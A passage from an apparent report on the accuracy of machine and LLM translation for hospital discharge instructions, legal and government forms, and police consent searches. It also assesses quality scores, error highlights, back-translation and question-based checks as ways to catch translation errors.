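Results for Vietnamese also vary. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), an early version of ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences and Google Translate mistranslated 10.6%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no potentially harmful errors in Vietnamese. The researchers adapted four short sheets from real discharge instructions, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. They translated the sheets into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese with the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google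 Translate from September 2024.

One hospital translator per language scored the results. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.79 out of 5, Copilot 3.60 and Google Translate 3.50. The only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored 3.75 and Google Translate 3.19. The translators flagged five potentially harmful errors in the Albanian and Portuguese output of Copilot and Google Translate, and none in ChatGPT-4's. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, and a tool that made harmful errors in 22% of its translations would still produce 12 without one about 5% of the time. The Vietnamese result also depends on a single translator, who scored the three tools almost equally and left no specific comments.

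Some translation errors originate in the English source text. NEJM Clinician summarised an older test of Google Translate on 100 emergency department instructions, in which 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm. In many of the faulty sentences, the doctor's English was inaccurate or idiosyncratic, or contained abbreviations. Kokorelias and colleagues likewise attribute the weaker Russian results to long and oddly worded source sentences. Mistranslated abbreviations were also among the harmful errors in the September 2024 test. Doctors who can't read the target language can still help prevent such errors by spelling out abbreviations and splitting long sentences before anyone translates the sheet.

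### Newer models and smaller languages

All the error rates above describe old software. OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with newer models, and Google and Microsoft change their translation services without changing the names. Even new publications may test old models. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026), a pilot study of medical consultation summaries, still used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. The 41% for Vietnamese sections in Seattle therefore can't be taken as the error rate of a current tool.

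The gap between languages is better established, because researchers have found it again with later systems. Brewster and colleagues tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o with a simple prompt that a clinician might write. Its Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, 1.2 points below the professionals', and raters preferred them in only 5% of comparisons. Somali was the only other language in which it did poorly. GPT-4o matched the professionals in Bengali (3.6 against 3.5), which researchers usually count among the languages with little digital text. Hospitals therefore cannot reliably predict a tool's quality in a language from the amount of text online. When professional translators edited GPT-4o's output, the Armenian score rose to 3.9, higher than professionals scored working alone.

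More recently, de Jesus and Nunes (2026), in *Labadain-MedQA*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate medical flashcards and patient information into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. They gave the model ten sample translations and had it revise its own spelling in a second pass, which is more careful than pasting text into a chatbot. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals then rated 100 short texts for medical accuracy and fluency without knowing who or what had translated them. The human translations averaged 4.43 out of 5 and Gemini's averaged 4.02. This gap is much smaller than the one found for Somali in 2025, but the texts, raters and scales all differ, and an average rating doesn't show how many translations were dangerous.

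*Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* cites an evaluation of 400 GPT-4o translations at two centres. Readability ratings were generally good, but some translations contained potentially harmful errors. Factual correctness varied significantly with the target language.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any study in this section, which date from late 2025. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 vaccine and cancer leaflets into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how close the meaning of each result was to the original, from 0 to 1. Tagalog and Haitian Creole, the two languages with the least training data, averaged 0.952, while Spanish, Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese averaged 0.948, a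 difference small enough to be due to chance. The scores hardly changed when a different model did the back-translation.

This suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least for formal leaflets in these languages, though it may not have closed. When the team compared the translations directly with professional ones, the languages with more data still scored higher on an automatic measure (0.879 against 0.837). That difference could reflect errors or just different wording. The models may also have seen the leaflets in training, since they are public, although shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of the combinations of model and language.

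The larger problem is that Anyaegbuna and colleagues used only automatic scores. They warn that such scores may miss an invented dose, or a "do not take" that has become "take". The omitted "not" in the Vietnamese discharge sheet, for example, could leave a similarity score almost unchanged. The team concludes that its results cannot justify relaxing the US requirement for human review of critical documents.

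## What goes wrong in legal and government texts

A legal term gets its meaning from the laws and courts of one country. Another country may not have the institution the term refers to, or may use a similar name for something with different rules. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (Biel, 2026) describes this mismatch as the main difficulty of legal translation. *Machine translation and legal terminology* (Killman) explains that translators may therefore render the same term differently from one document to the next. By contrast, ibuprofen is the same drug in Vietnam as in Britain, so a pharmacist who reads Vietnamese can tell whether a discharge sheet names it correctly.

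Some legal wording is also vague on purpose. Legislators write "reasonable" or "without undue delay" because they cannot foresee every case, and they let officials and judges decide what the words require. Suppose a housing office tells tenants to report a change of income "within a reasonable time", and the translation says "within a few days". The translation is clearer than the original, but it gives a deadline that the original does not. A tenant who has spent three weeks in hospital may conclude that she has already broken the rules and say nothing, although the office might well have excused the delay. Biel warns that small shifts in meaning can change somebody's rights, yet the translator also has to preserve the flexibility that the law needs.

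### A question about a trust

Suppose a council's form for help with rent asks, "Do you have any money or property held in trust?" In English law, property is held in trust when one person, the trustee, legally owns it but must use it for someone else's benefit. Spanish law has no general equivalent. Mexican law has the *fideicomiso*, which resembles a trust, but only an authorised institution such as a bank can act as trustee. In Spain, the same word is used mainly in inheritance law.

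The applicant is a 22-year-old from Mexico. Her grandfather died in England and left savings that her uncle must hold for her until she is 25. The correct answer to the question is yes. A translator could phrase the question in Spanish in at least four ways.

| Choice | What the applicant reads | What she may do | Possible legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the English word | *trust* | Guess, or leave the question blank | The question still refers to English law, but her answer may be missing or wrong |
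| Use the nearest Spanish term | *fideicomiso* | Answer no, because no bank is involved | She fails to declare the savings, and may have to repay money or face an accusation of fraud |
| Describe the arrangement | Money or property that another person manages for you | Answer yes | The council learns of the savings, but people whose relatives merely help with their bank accounts will also answer yes |
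| Keep the English word and explain it | *trust*, with a sentence about who owns the property and who benefits | Probably answer yes | The form now contains an explanation of English law that the council never wrote but will have to stand by |

All four are defensible, unlike *confianza*, which means trust in the sense of confidence and would be an error. The best choice depends on what the text is for. In a contract that an English court will interpret, the English word may be safest. On a form that ordinary people fill in alone, the last option is probably best, provided a lawyer has approved the explanation.

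If the council accuses the applicant of hiding money, she can ask why the form said *fideicomiso*. A human translator might answer that the council had asked for a version for readers in Spain, or that its lawyers had chosen the word. A tribunal can examine such reasons, even if they are poor. With an unreviewed AI translation, nobody weighed the options, so there are no such reasons for a tribunal to examine. An explanation that an LLM generates afterwards would not show that anyone had considered Mexican applicants before the form went out.

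An institution can make some of these decisions in advance by approving a glossary. Biel notes that users of eTranslation, the European Commission's NMT system, can upload one. A glossary also reduces inconsistency, which professional translators name as one of the main weaknesses of machine translation in legal work. Lawyers tend to assume that a new term means a new thing, so a form that uses *fideicomiso* on page 2 and *trust* on page 5 seems to refer to two different things. But a glossary with a single Spanish entry gives the same word to readers from Spain and Mexico, so someone still has to decide which readers the entry is for.

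### Tests on official documents, laws and judgments

The most direct evidence on government documents comes from *Machine translation for language access in government settings* (Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo, 2026), which compared ways of translating "vital documents" from English into Spanish. In US practice, these are the documents people need to obtain a public service or understand their rights. Twenty-seven professional translators translated texts from scratch, post-edited AI translations and evaluated quality under an adapted version of MQM, while software logged their keystrokes and time. The AI translations came from GPT-4 and two NMT engines, DeepL and Google Translate.

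GPT-4 had higher overall quality scores than either engine. Post-editing took significantly less time than translating from scratch and produced similar overall quality. This is a good argument for letting professionals start from an AI draft, but not for publishing the draft uncorrected, because the comparison with human translation used text that a professional had already corrected. An overall MQM score can also hide a critical error. A council should not expect the same result in Somali, given the gap between the two languages in hospital tests.

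Rankings of translation systems can depend on whether people or automatic measures judge the output. An earlier paper, *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru, 2024), compared two LLMs with Google Translate on legal texts in four language pairs. Google Translate generally scored higher on automatic measures, but professional translators rated the LLMs, especially GPT-4, as comparable or slightly better. Many automatic measures reward similarity to one human translation. In the trust example, such a measure would give lower scores to three of the four defensible answers.

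The European Commission has had more practice with machine translation of legal texts than almost any other public body. In 2017, its Polish translators judged only half of the previous system's output suitable for post-editing, according to Stefaniak (2020), who works in the Commission's translation department. That November, the Commission launched eTranslation. Stefaniak's 2022 evaluation covered legal terminology in all 24 official EU languages. According to Biel's summary, the system's handling of terms varied greatly with the language pair, the type of legal text and the kind of term.

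The Commission offers unusually favourable conditions for machine translation. EU institutions have published the same laws in many languages for decades, maintain a shared terminology database, and employ professional translators to check the output. A tool that handled terms unevenly there would probably do no better for a town hall that pastes letters into a browser. The system has changed since 2022, so those weaknesses may be gone. Even so, a good result for a regulation in French is poor evidence of how well a tool will translate a court summons in Estonian.

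In Swiss data, translation quality also depended on the type of text. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 matched Swiss legal translations, including laws, press releases and headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points a judgment decides. The leading LLMs of the time did best on every type of document. Specialised translation systems did well on laws but worse on headnotes, possibly because laws repeat fixed formulas, whereas a headnote compresses an argument into a few sentences. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

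These results rank systems against each other, so even the best system may not be good enough for a court. *TransLaw* (2025) describes the Swiss results as unsatisfactory, and reports wrong legal word choices and invented terms when LLMs translated Hong Kong judgments from English into Chinese. Hong Kong is a demanding test because its common law operates in both languages, and its official Chinese terms can differ from those used in mainland China. A model trained mostly on mainland texts could therefore choose a correct mainland term that is wrong in Hong Kong law. The *TransLaw* team built a system that uses a Hong Kong legal glossary and revises its drafts in several rounds. This should help with established terms, but a glossary can't determine how to translate a new one.

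*Towards English* (2026) gives the clearest breakdown of terminology errors. It tests legal translation from English into Mizo, a much smaller language spoken mainly in north-east India. The researchers adapted NLLB, an open NMT model from Meta, and compared its wording with a human translator's in 230 passages containing legal terms.

- In 65.2% of the passages, the system made the same choice as the translator.
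- In 21.7%, it kept an English word, such as "evidence", that the translator had replaced with a Mizo one.
- In 8.3%, it did the opposite and invented a Mizo version of a word, such as "affidavit", that the translator had kept in English.
- In 3%, it used a different but acceptable Mizo term. The researchers did not count these as errors.

In another case, the system translated "accused" as a Mizo word for "troublemaker". This would suggest to a defendant that the court had already decided against them, although it must presume them innocent. Keeping "evidence" in English also counts as an error, but a Mizo lawyer would hardly notice it. The percentages therefore show how often the system departed from one translator's habits, but give little indication of how often it changed somebody's legal position.

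The test also shows how an overall score can overstate a system's quality. This system scored highest where it could copy the English. Its BLEU score, an automatic measure of wording shared with a human translation, reached 34 in passages with abbreviations and 32 in those with the names of statutes, but was just under 20 in passages with legal terms.

### Public messages in garbled Chinese and Creole

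Public bodies do not always check their translations, even short ones. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Australia's Department of Home Affairs used a paid Google Translate service for its website to give migrants information as quickly as possible. In November 2020, ABC News reported that some of the government's translated health messages were "nonsensical". Wang (2025) retells the case in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*. One government tweet was meant to direct Chinese speakers to "Information in your language", but the Chinese meant something like "Use your language supplied information".

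The line was visibly broken, so nobody would have misunderstood the virus because of it. But it was supposed to lead readers to all the other advice, and community representatives had reason to fear that people would stop trusting the source. The department did need to work quickly, but that does not explain the tweet very well, since anyone who reads Chinese could have checked four English words in less than a minute.

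Wang also cites a 2023 report by The Guardian about CBP One, an app that the US government then required asylum seekers to use when booking an appointment at the border. In the Haitian Creole version, the FAQ page was largely a string of letters without spaces or the necessary accents. This looks more like a fault in how the app stored or displayed the text than a translation error. The effect was the same for someone trying to book an appointment, and one Creole speaker could have found the problem by checking the app before release.

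In these cases the government published the text, but a government can also make the public translate. In February 2023, the UK Home Office sent some asylum seekers a questionnaire with more than 50 questions, told them to answer in English and recommended online translation tools to those who could not. If they did not return it within 20 working days, the Home Office could treat their claim as withdrawn. Officials could not compare the English answers with what the applicants had meant, so if a tool had turned "I" into "we", the mistake would have looked like the applicant's own statement.

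In the United States, immigration officers used machine translation themselves. BBC News reported in 2019 that a staff manual for vetting refugees recommended pasting foreign-language text into tools such as Google Translate as "the most efficient approach". The manual acknowledged that the tools might not fully understand dialect or colloquial language. It left individual officers to decide whether to ask for a human translator, though an officer who cannot read the original has little basis for deciding.

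### Consent to a police search through Google Translate

Few mistranslations receive as much scrutiny as one that a criminal case depends on. The US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police without a warrant often rely on the driver's consent to search a car. If the driver later challenges the search, the government must prove that the consent was voluntary. If the court finds the search unlawful, it can suppress the evidence, so prosecutors cannot use it.

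In *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a case in the US District Court for the District of Kansas, state trooper Ryan Wolting had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, a Spanish-speaking driver, at about three in the morning. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on a laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. Wolting testified that he typed "Can I search the car?" or "Can I search your car?" and pointed to his eyes and then to the car. Cruz-Zamora said "yeah" and "go", and Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

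Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* The verb *buscar* means to look for something, so the trooper's question became "Can I look for the car?" The tool translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" A professional interpreter testified that Cruz-Zamora said nine times during the stop that he did not understand.

The in-car camera recorded his answers, but nothing recorded what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen. Judge Carlos Murguia therefore could not tell which question the "yeah" answered, and he ruled that the government had failed to prove consent.

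The government also argued that Wolting had relied on Google's translation in good faith, and that a trooper who speaks no Spanish could not check a human interpreter either. That is true, but an interpreter can ask what the trooper means, notice that the driver is confused, and explain the choice of words in court. Murguia thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination. He found it unreasonable to rely on it for consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when more reliable translation was available, and he suppressed the evidence.

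Three years later, in *United States of America v. Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the US District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania also found the consent invalid but let the evidence in. Corporal Mark Conrad had stopped Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza for speeding and spoken to her through the app on his phone. The app made some obvious mistakes, turning her boyfriend, a truck driver, into "a trailer" and her plan to call him into a plan to "mark" him. Conrad eventually said into the phone that he would "like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The app turned this request into a statement by making the "okay?" part of the sentence. According to an FBI linguist, the Spanish meant "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right."

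Ramirez-Mendoza nodded and said "uh-huh". She testified that she had understood him to say he liked to check cars. Conrad found a large package of fentanyl.

The app had used the verb *registrar*. The government offered no evidence that this word means "to search", and Chief Judge Matthew Brann refused to assume it. "Search" is a standard meaning of *registrar*, and the verb suits a car search better than *buscar* does, but the government lost the point because it had not proved the translation. Brann also declined to presume that the FBI linguist's translated transcript was accurate, because prosecutors had not called her to explain her method. Even if it was accurate, he reasoned, it would hurt the government, because an officer who announces a search puts more pressure on a driver than one who asks.

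Brann accepted that Google Translate could support basic conversation, but he wrote that this was not enough for consent because the app "need only fail once". After several bizarre translations, a reasonable officer would have checked that the driver understood. The search was still lawful, and the government kept its evidence, because Conrad had probable cause to search without consent. Ramirez-Mendoza had shown false identification, had two phones and had made a rapid trip from California. The car smelled strongly of air freshener, had a single key and belonged to somebody else.

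Other courts have accepted consent obtained through translation software. In *United States v. Salas Antuna*, a Texas case from 2017, the officer used almost the same faulty phrase as Wolting, *puedo buscar*, but he had first asked in English while pointing to the boot of the car, and the driver opened it. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a Georgia case from 2020, a certified translation of the conversation indicated that the driver had agreed. In both cases, the court had evidence of consent beyond the app's wording.

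The evidence of mistranslation was weaker in a more recent appeal. In *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres*, Judge Griffin (2025), writing for the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, upheld a search in Kentucky. The trooper had shown the driver typed questions in Spanish, and the driver had answered in English and nodded when asked for permission to search. His lawyers submitted screenshots in which Google Translate turned "search" into a Spanish word for "register". Griffin found this hypothetical because nothing showed that the app had mistranslated the actual question, and the driver had not seemed confused. If the word in the screenshots was *registrar*, the translation may have been correct, because *registrar* can also mean "to search".

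The driver's calm is still weak evidence that the Spanish was right, since a fluent mistranslation may confuse nobody. The appeal court also had to view the evidence in the government's favour and could overturn the lower court's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as a precedent. Even so, it shows that the outcome of a case can depend heavily on which side a gap in the record counts against. The missing questions counted against the government in Kansas, while the lack of proof of a mistranslation counted against the driver in Kentucky.

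State courts face the same issue. In December 2021, the full Superior Court of Pennsylvania held in *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* that another driver had not knowingly or voluntarily agreed to a search, and it upheld the suppression of the evidence (Dubow, 2021). According to the law firm Goldstein Mehta LLC, the judges were influenced by evidence that Google Translate had produced inaccurate and nonsensical translations, and by the officer's use of the word "see" when asking for consent.

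Brann observed that when no translator is available, the best practice appears to be having the driver read and sign a consent form accurately translated in advance. This is a simpler option for the police than a better app. Conrad's department used consent forms, but he had not checked whether he had one in his car.

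## What quality scores, highlights and back-translation tell a user

A nurse who cannot read Vietnamese can still use software to look for signs that a translation is wrong. Researchers have studied five kinds of automatic signal, none of which requires a bilingual reader.

| Signal | What the software compares or translates | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-estimation score | Source text and translation | A number, or a label based on it |
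| Error highlights | Source text and translation | Coloured passages in the translation |
| LLM explanation | Source text and translation | A few sentences of English |
| Back-translation | The translation alone | An English text to compare with the original |
| Question-and-answer table | Source text and back-translation | English questions, each with two answers |

Four of these give the nurse something in English. The highlights appear on the Vietnamese text.

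### Quality-estimation scores

Quality estimation predicts how good a translation is without a human translation to compare it with. Researchers often use models from the COMET family, and *CometKiwi* (2022) describes one that uses only the source text and its translation. The model converts both texts into long lists of numbers, and its final layer reduces these to a single score.

Developers train such a model on translations that people have already rated. For each one, the model predicts a rating, and the training software adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

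`error = (y − ŷ)²`

Here `y` is the human rating and `ŷ` is the prediction. If people rated a translation 0.9 and the model predicts 0.6, the error is 0.3² = 0.09. The score therefore predicts the rating a person would give. A score of 0.85 doesn't mean the translation has an 85% chance of being correct, or that 85% of its sentences are correct.

The model can only learn from the ratings it is given. In *xCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) trained a later model of this kind on about a million simple ratings in 36 language pairs and 176,000 more detailed MQM annotations in 14. They point out that MQM collections usually contain very few critical errors, so a model has few examples to learn from of the errors that matter most to a hospital. To compensate, they added artificial hallucinations, for example by replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence.

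The larger version of xCOMET was good at recognising complete failures. In a German to English test, it scored more than 90% of translations unrelated to the source below 10 out of 100. Subtler differences are harder to score. In the 2022 tests of CometKiwi, one of the better versions had an average rank correlation with MQM ratings of about 0.46 across three language pairs, and only about 0.27 in one of them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked the translations in the same order as the human reviewers, and 0 would mean no relationship.

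Newer models have not solved the problem. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) compared dozens of scoring systems with human ratings in 16 language pairs. Large LLMs were the best at deciding which translation system was better overall, but three older and simpler measures did best on individual passages. One of them, chrF, counts the short sequences of letters that a translation shares with a human translation of the same text. A hospital can't use such a measure on a new discharge sheet, because the measure requires a human translation, which the hospital could give to the family instead.

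Special test sets also showed that scoring systems could give good scores to fluent text with an irrelevant meaning, and that their scores agreed poorly with human ratings in languages with little training data, where a hospital would need the scores most.

### Error highlights

A highlight has the advantage of pointing to a particular place. xCOMET labels every token in the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It then joins neighbouring error tokens into one highlighted passage, which takes the most serious label found in it. The software can also turn the highlights into a score, by adding up penalty points `e` as in MQM:

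`e = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors`

`score = (25 − e) / 25`, or 0 if `e` is 25 or more

Of the two invented Vietnamese discharge sheets described earlier, Version A has ten minor errors, which give it an `e` of 10 and a score of 0.6. Version B, whose only error is the missing "not", also scores 0.6 if xCOMET labels that error critical, but 0.8 if it labels it major.

An omission is also hard to highlight, because the software can only mark the words around the missing word.

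In artificial tests, xCOMET found most serious errors. Guerreiro and colleagues took English translations of Chinese and Hebrew texts in which the model had found no errors, and inserted some. The model flagged no error in only 0.2% of the Chinese examples with a negation error, and in about 4% to 5% of the Hebrew ones. It missed at most 3.2% of changed numbers. Added text was harder to detect. In translations from Chinese, the larger model missed 10.7% of additions and the smaller one missed 3.7%. These results are encouraging for errors such as a missing "not", but they come from translation into English, and an error that software inserts into a clean sentence is probably easier to find than a natural one.

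Researchers usually measure how well highlights match human annotation with an F1 score, which combines precision `P` (the share of highlighted characters that a person also marked) and recall `R` (the share of the person's marked characters that the software highlighted):

`F1 = 2PR / (P + R)`

Suppose an annotator marks a ten-letter word and the software highlights 20 letters, five of them in that word. Precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is 33%, although the highlight would have led a bilingual reader to the right place. This measure is so strict that even human annotators do not score highly against each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that human annotators reached 47% in WMT's 2025 evaluation, while the best software reached 9% to 13%. These scores show that the software's highlights were much less reliable than a second person's,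 but they do not mean that it found only one error in ten.

People who read both languages may still find highlights useful. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with software suggestions and 0.5 without them. They could check each suggestion against the source, which the nurse cannot do. They may also have made some of the extra marks because they accepted whatever the software suggested, a problem that affects professional reviewers too.

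### What a flag means when critical errors are rare

A hospital or council might use scores or highlights to decide which parts of a text a person should read. Whether this is safe depends on how common critical errors are and how good the tool is.

Suppose a council has 1,000 translated segments, of which 20 contain a critical error. Its tool flags 70% of those 20 and mistakenly flags 5% of the other 980.

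- True flags: 70% of 20 = 14
- Missed errors: 20 − 14 = 6
- False flags: 5% of 980 = 49

A bilingual reviewer who reads only the 63 flagged segments saves a lot of time and can correct 14 critical errors. But 49 of the flagged segments (78%) have no critical error, and after many false alarms the reviewer may start approving flagged segments without checking them carefully. The other six critical errors reach the public in segments that nobody has read. If the 1,000 segments make up 100 letters, and no letter has more than one critical error, correcting the 14 errors reduces the number of letters with a critical error from 20 to six.

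Among the 937 unflagged segments, about one in 156 has a critical error, compared with one in 50 before the check. Whether that improvement is enough depends on what the text is for, and the council would need to know the figure to decide.

The same tool gives very different results in a language that the translation system handles badly, as Microsoft's did with Somali in the Seattle hospital test. If half of 1,000 segments had a critical error, the tool would flag 350 of them correctly and only 25 others by mistake, so 93% of its flags would be right. But 150 of the 625 unflagged segments, nearly a quarter, would also have a critical error. These figures assume that the tool works equally well in both languages, which the WMT results make unlikely.

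A supplier that quotes only the tool's accuracy can hide all this. In the first example, the tool classifies 945 of the 1,000 segments correctly, or 94.5%. A tool that never flagged anything would get 98% right and catch no errors. *Beyond Prompts* describes a related problem, that averages giving every segment equal weight can make tools that miss many errors look better than they are. It therefore reports separately how many of the severe errors a tool finds, which is the figure a hospital should ask for first.

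For 2026, WMT introduced a task that is close to the council's decision. Software has to say whether each segment is free of errors, so that an organisation can publish the clean ones without further human work. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Because clean and faulty segments are unlikely to be equally common, the organisers chose the Matthews correlation coefficient as their main measure:

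`MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))`

TP is the number of correct flags, FP is false flags, FN is missed errors, and TN is clean segments left unflagged. A perfect tool scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The council's tool would score about 0.37, a much more realistic measure of its performance than 94.5%.

### How back-translation hides errors and invents them

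To make a back-translation, the user has a translation tool translate the target text back into the original language. An English-speaking doctor, for example, can then compare the back-translation with the original English. Back-translating takes one click in many translation apps, so it is probably the easiest check for people who don't know the target language.

A difference between the two English texts can come from either translation, and agreement between them can be misleading. The earlier ear clinic letter shows both problems, using invented back-translations. A real tool might produce different ones.

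| English original | Spanish translation | Back-translation | What the user would probably think |
|---|---|---|---|
| This letter is about your hearing. | Wrong: *audiencia*, a court hearing | This letter is about your hearing. | The Spanish is right |
| This letter is about your hearing. | Right: *audición*, the sense of hearing | This letter is about your audition. | The Spanish is wrong |
| Do not take ibuprofen. | Wrong: the "not" is missing | Take ibuprofen. | The Spanish is wrong |

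In the first row, the error doesn't show in the back-translation because "hearing" has both meanings. In the second row, the translation is correct but the back-translation makes it look wrong, because *audición* can also mean an audition. Using a different tool for the back-translation would not fix the first problem, since any competent translator would turn *audiencia* into "hearing". The same problem affects the council's form about property held in trust, where *fideicomiso* would probably come back as "trust" and nothing in the English would show that a Mexican applicant might think of a bank.

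Back-translation can also hide errors in the first translation. Translation software tends to produce likely sentences, so it may turn garbled Vietnamese into smooth English while the family still receives the garbled version.

Back-translation should be better at exposing a lost "not", a changed dose or a missing instruction, because these errors usually remain when the text is translated back. The author can also make the check more informative by removing ambiguity from the source. If the clinic had written "your ability to hear", a translation about a court would probably have looked wrong when translated back into English.

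A matching back-translation can make people too confident. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study in which people had to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Seeing back-translations made them much more confident in their messages but didn't improve the translations.

Companies that sell translation software are also working on the more elaborate signals. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two models from the Google Translate team, one that predicts quality scores and one that marks errors with their severity and category. Microsoft Translator and the translation software company Phrase also entered scoring systems in WMT's 2025 evaluation. These were research entries, so they do not show that a nurse using the companies' products would see a score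 or a highlight.

### Why an LLM's explanation is a second opinion

An LLM can comment on a translation in plain English, which is much easier to understand than a score of 0.6. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, an open LLM from Meta, English sentences with their Spanish translations. They asked it to evaluate each translation in fewer than three sentences. The explanations averaged 46 words.

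Llama received only those two texts, with no information about which other words the translation system might have used, how probable they were, or whether anyone had supplied a glossary. Like a second translator's opinion, its explanation can be correct and useful, but it is not evidence of why the system produced a particular word.

The same is true if the user asks the LLM that made the translation. Suppose the ear clinic's receptionist asks a chatbot why it wrote *audiencia*. It might answer that the letter seemed official and that *audiencia* is the usual legal term. The chatbot generated this explanation after the translation, as a likely answer to the receptionist's question. It had picked *audiencia* as the more probable word, and there was no stored reason for it to look up. A complaints officer who wants to know how the letter came about would learn more from the name of the model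 and the exact text the receptionist pasted in.

A second check is also less useful when it comes from a system similar to the one that produced the translation. If two LLMs were trained on much the same texts, both may treat *audiencia* as natural wording, and the explanation will then describe the error as a good choice.

### How question-and-answer tables work

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) presents a way to make back-translations easier to check. Its software looks for facts that a reader could get from the original but not from the translation.

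1. GPT-4o splits the source text into short facts. Another model removes any that contradict the source. An average sentence yields about three usable facts.
2. Llama 3 70B writes questions about them.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English.
4. Llama answers every question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. The user sees both answers, or the software calculates how similar they are.

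Suppose a discharge sheet reads "Take one tablet daily with food. Do not take ibuprofen." The Vietnamese translation has lost both "with food" and "not". An invented table might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the back-translation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tablets should the patient take each day? | One | One | 1 |
| What should the patient take the tablet with? | Food | Not stated | 0 |
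| Should the patient take ibuprofen? | No | Yes | 0 |

The overall score is the average similarity of the `N` pairs of answers:

`AskQE = (1/N) × Σ D(a_source, a_back)`

`D` is the similarity of two answers, `a_source` and `a_back`, and Σ is the sum over all questions. Here the score is 1/3, or 0.33. But if a longer sheet produced ten questions and only the one about ibuprofen had conflicting answers, the score would be 0.9. A doctor who saw only that average might release the sheet, but would notice the conflict immediately in the table.

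The table can't reveal an error that no question covers. The researchers also found that AskQE had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which could matter in a list of symptoms. The method also misses errors that back-translation hides. For the ear clinic's letter, the answer to "What is the letter about?" would be "your hearing" both times. The researchers assumed that a good translation system would be unlikely to mask errors when translating back, but ambiguous English words are an obvious exception.

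AskQE distinguished minor errors from serious ones well when researchers had inserted the errors deliberately. By one measure of shared words, translations with spelling mistakes scored 0.815 on average, and those with a phrase whose meaning had changed scored 0.496. The difference nearly disappeared with natural errors in biomedical translations. Translations whose worst error was critical scored 0.688 on average, and those with nothing worse than a neutral remark scored 0.736. With averages this close, the two groups' scores must overlap a great deal, so a low score is weak evidence of a critical error.

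The researchers also simulated a user who accepts or rejects each biomedical translation. The best version of AskQE led to the right decision 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for an automatic comparison of the source and back-translation and 63.8% for xCOMET's score. But a much cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when the answers to about five questions conflicted, was right almost as often, at 74.2%. Since AskQE generated an average of only 3.4 questions, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. Most of the translations were probably acceptable to begin with, so the simulation mainly rewarded accepting them.

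### A trial with 65 doctors

Quality scores, highlights and back-translations are useful only if they help people make better decisions. Mehandru and colleagues tested this with 65 doctors in the United States who spoke no Chinese. The doctors read 28 sentences from six real emergency department discharge instructions, together with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They first judged the translations without help, then judged them again, 30 doctors with a quality label and 35 with a back-translation.

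The errors were Google Translate's own. Three bilingual doctors had judged 13 of the 28 translations inadequate and agreed on how much harm each translation could do. The failure rate was high partly because the researchers had deliberately looked for complex sentences and words with several meanings.

The labels came from a COMET model whose scores ran from −1 to 1. To make the scores readable, the team divided them into three groups, using one bilingual doctor's ratings of 125 other sentences. The team labelled translations scoring above 0.101 as consistent with the source in meaning, those between 0.072 and 0.101 as keeping most of the meaning, and those below 0.072 as keeping only some. The middle group spans only 0.029 points, so a small change in score could move a translation from the worst label to the best.

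Nine translations carried a moderate or greater risk of harm. Two of them received the best label, five the middle one and two the worst. The only life-threatening error was in one of the two with the worst label, but the labels on the other seven suggested that little or nothing was wrong.

| What the English sentence was about | Risk from the translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
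|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and three medicines for it | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
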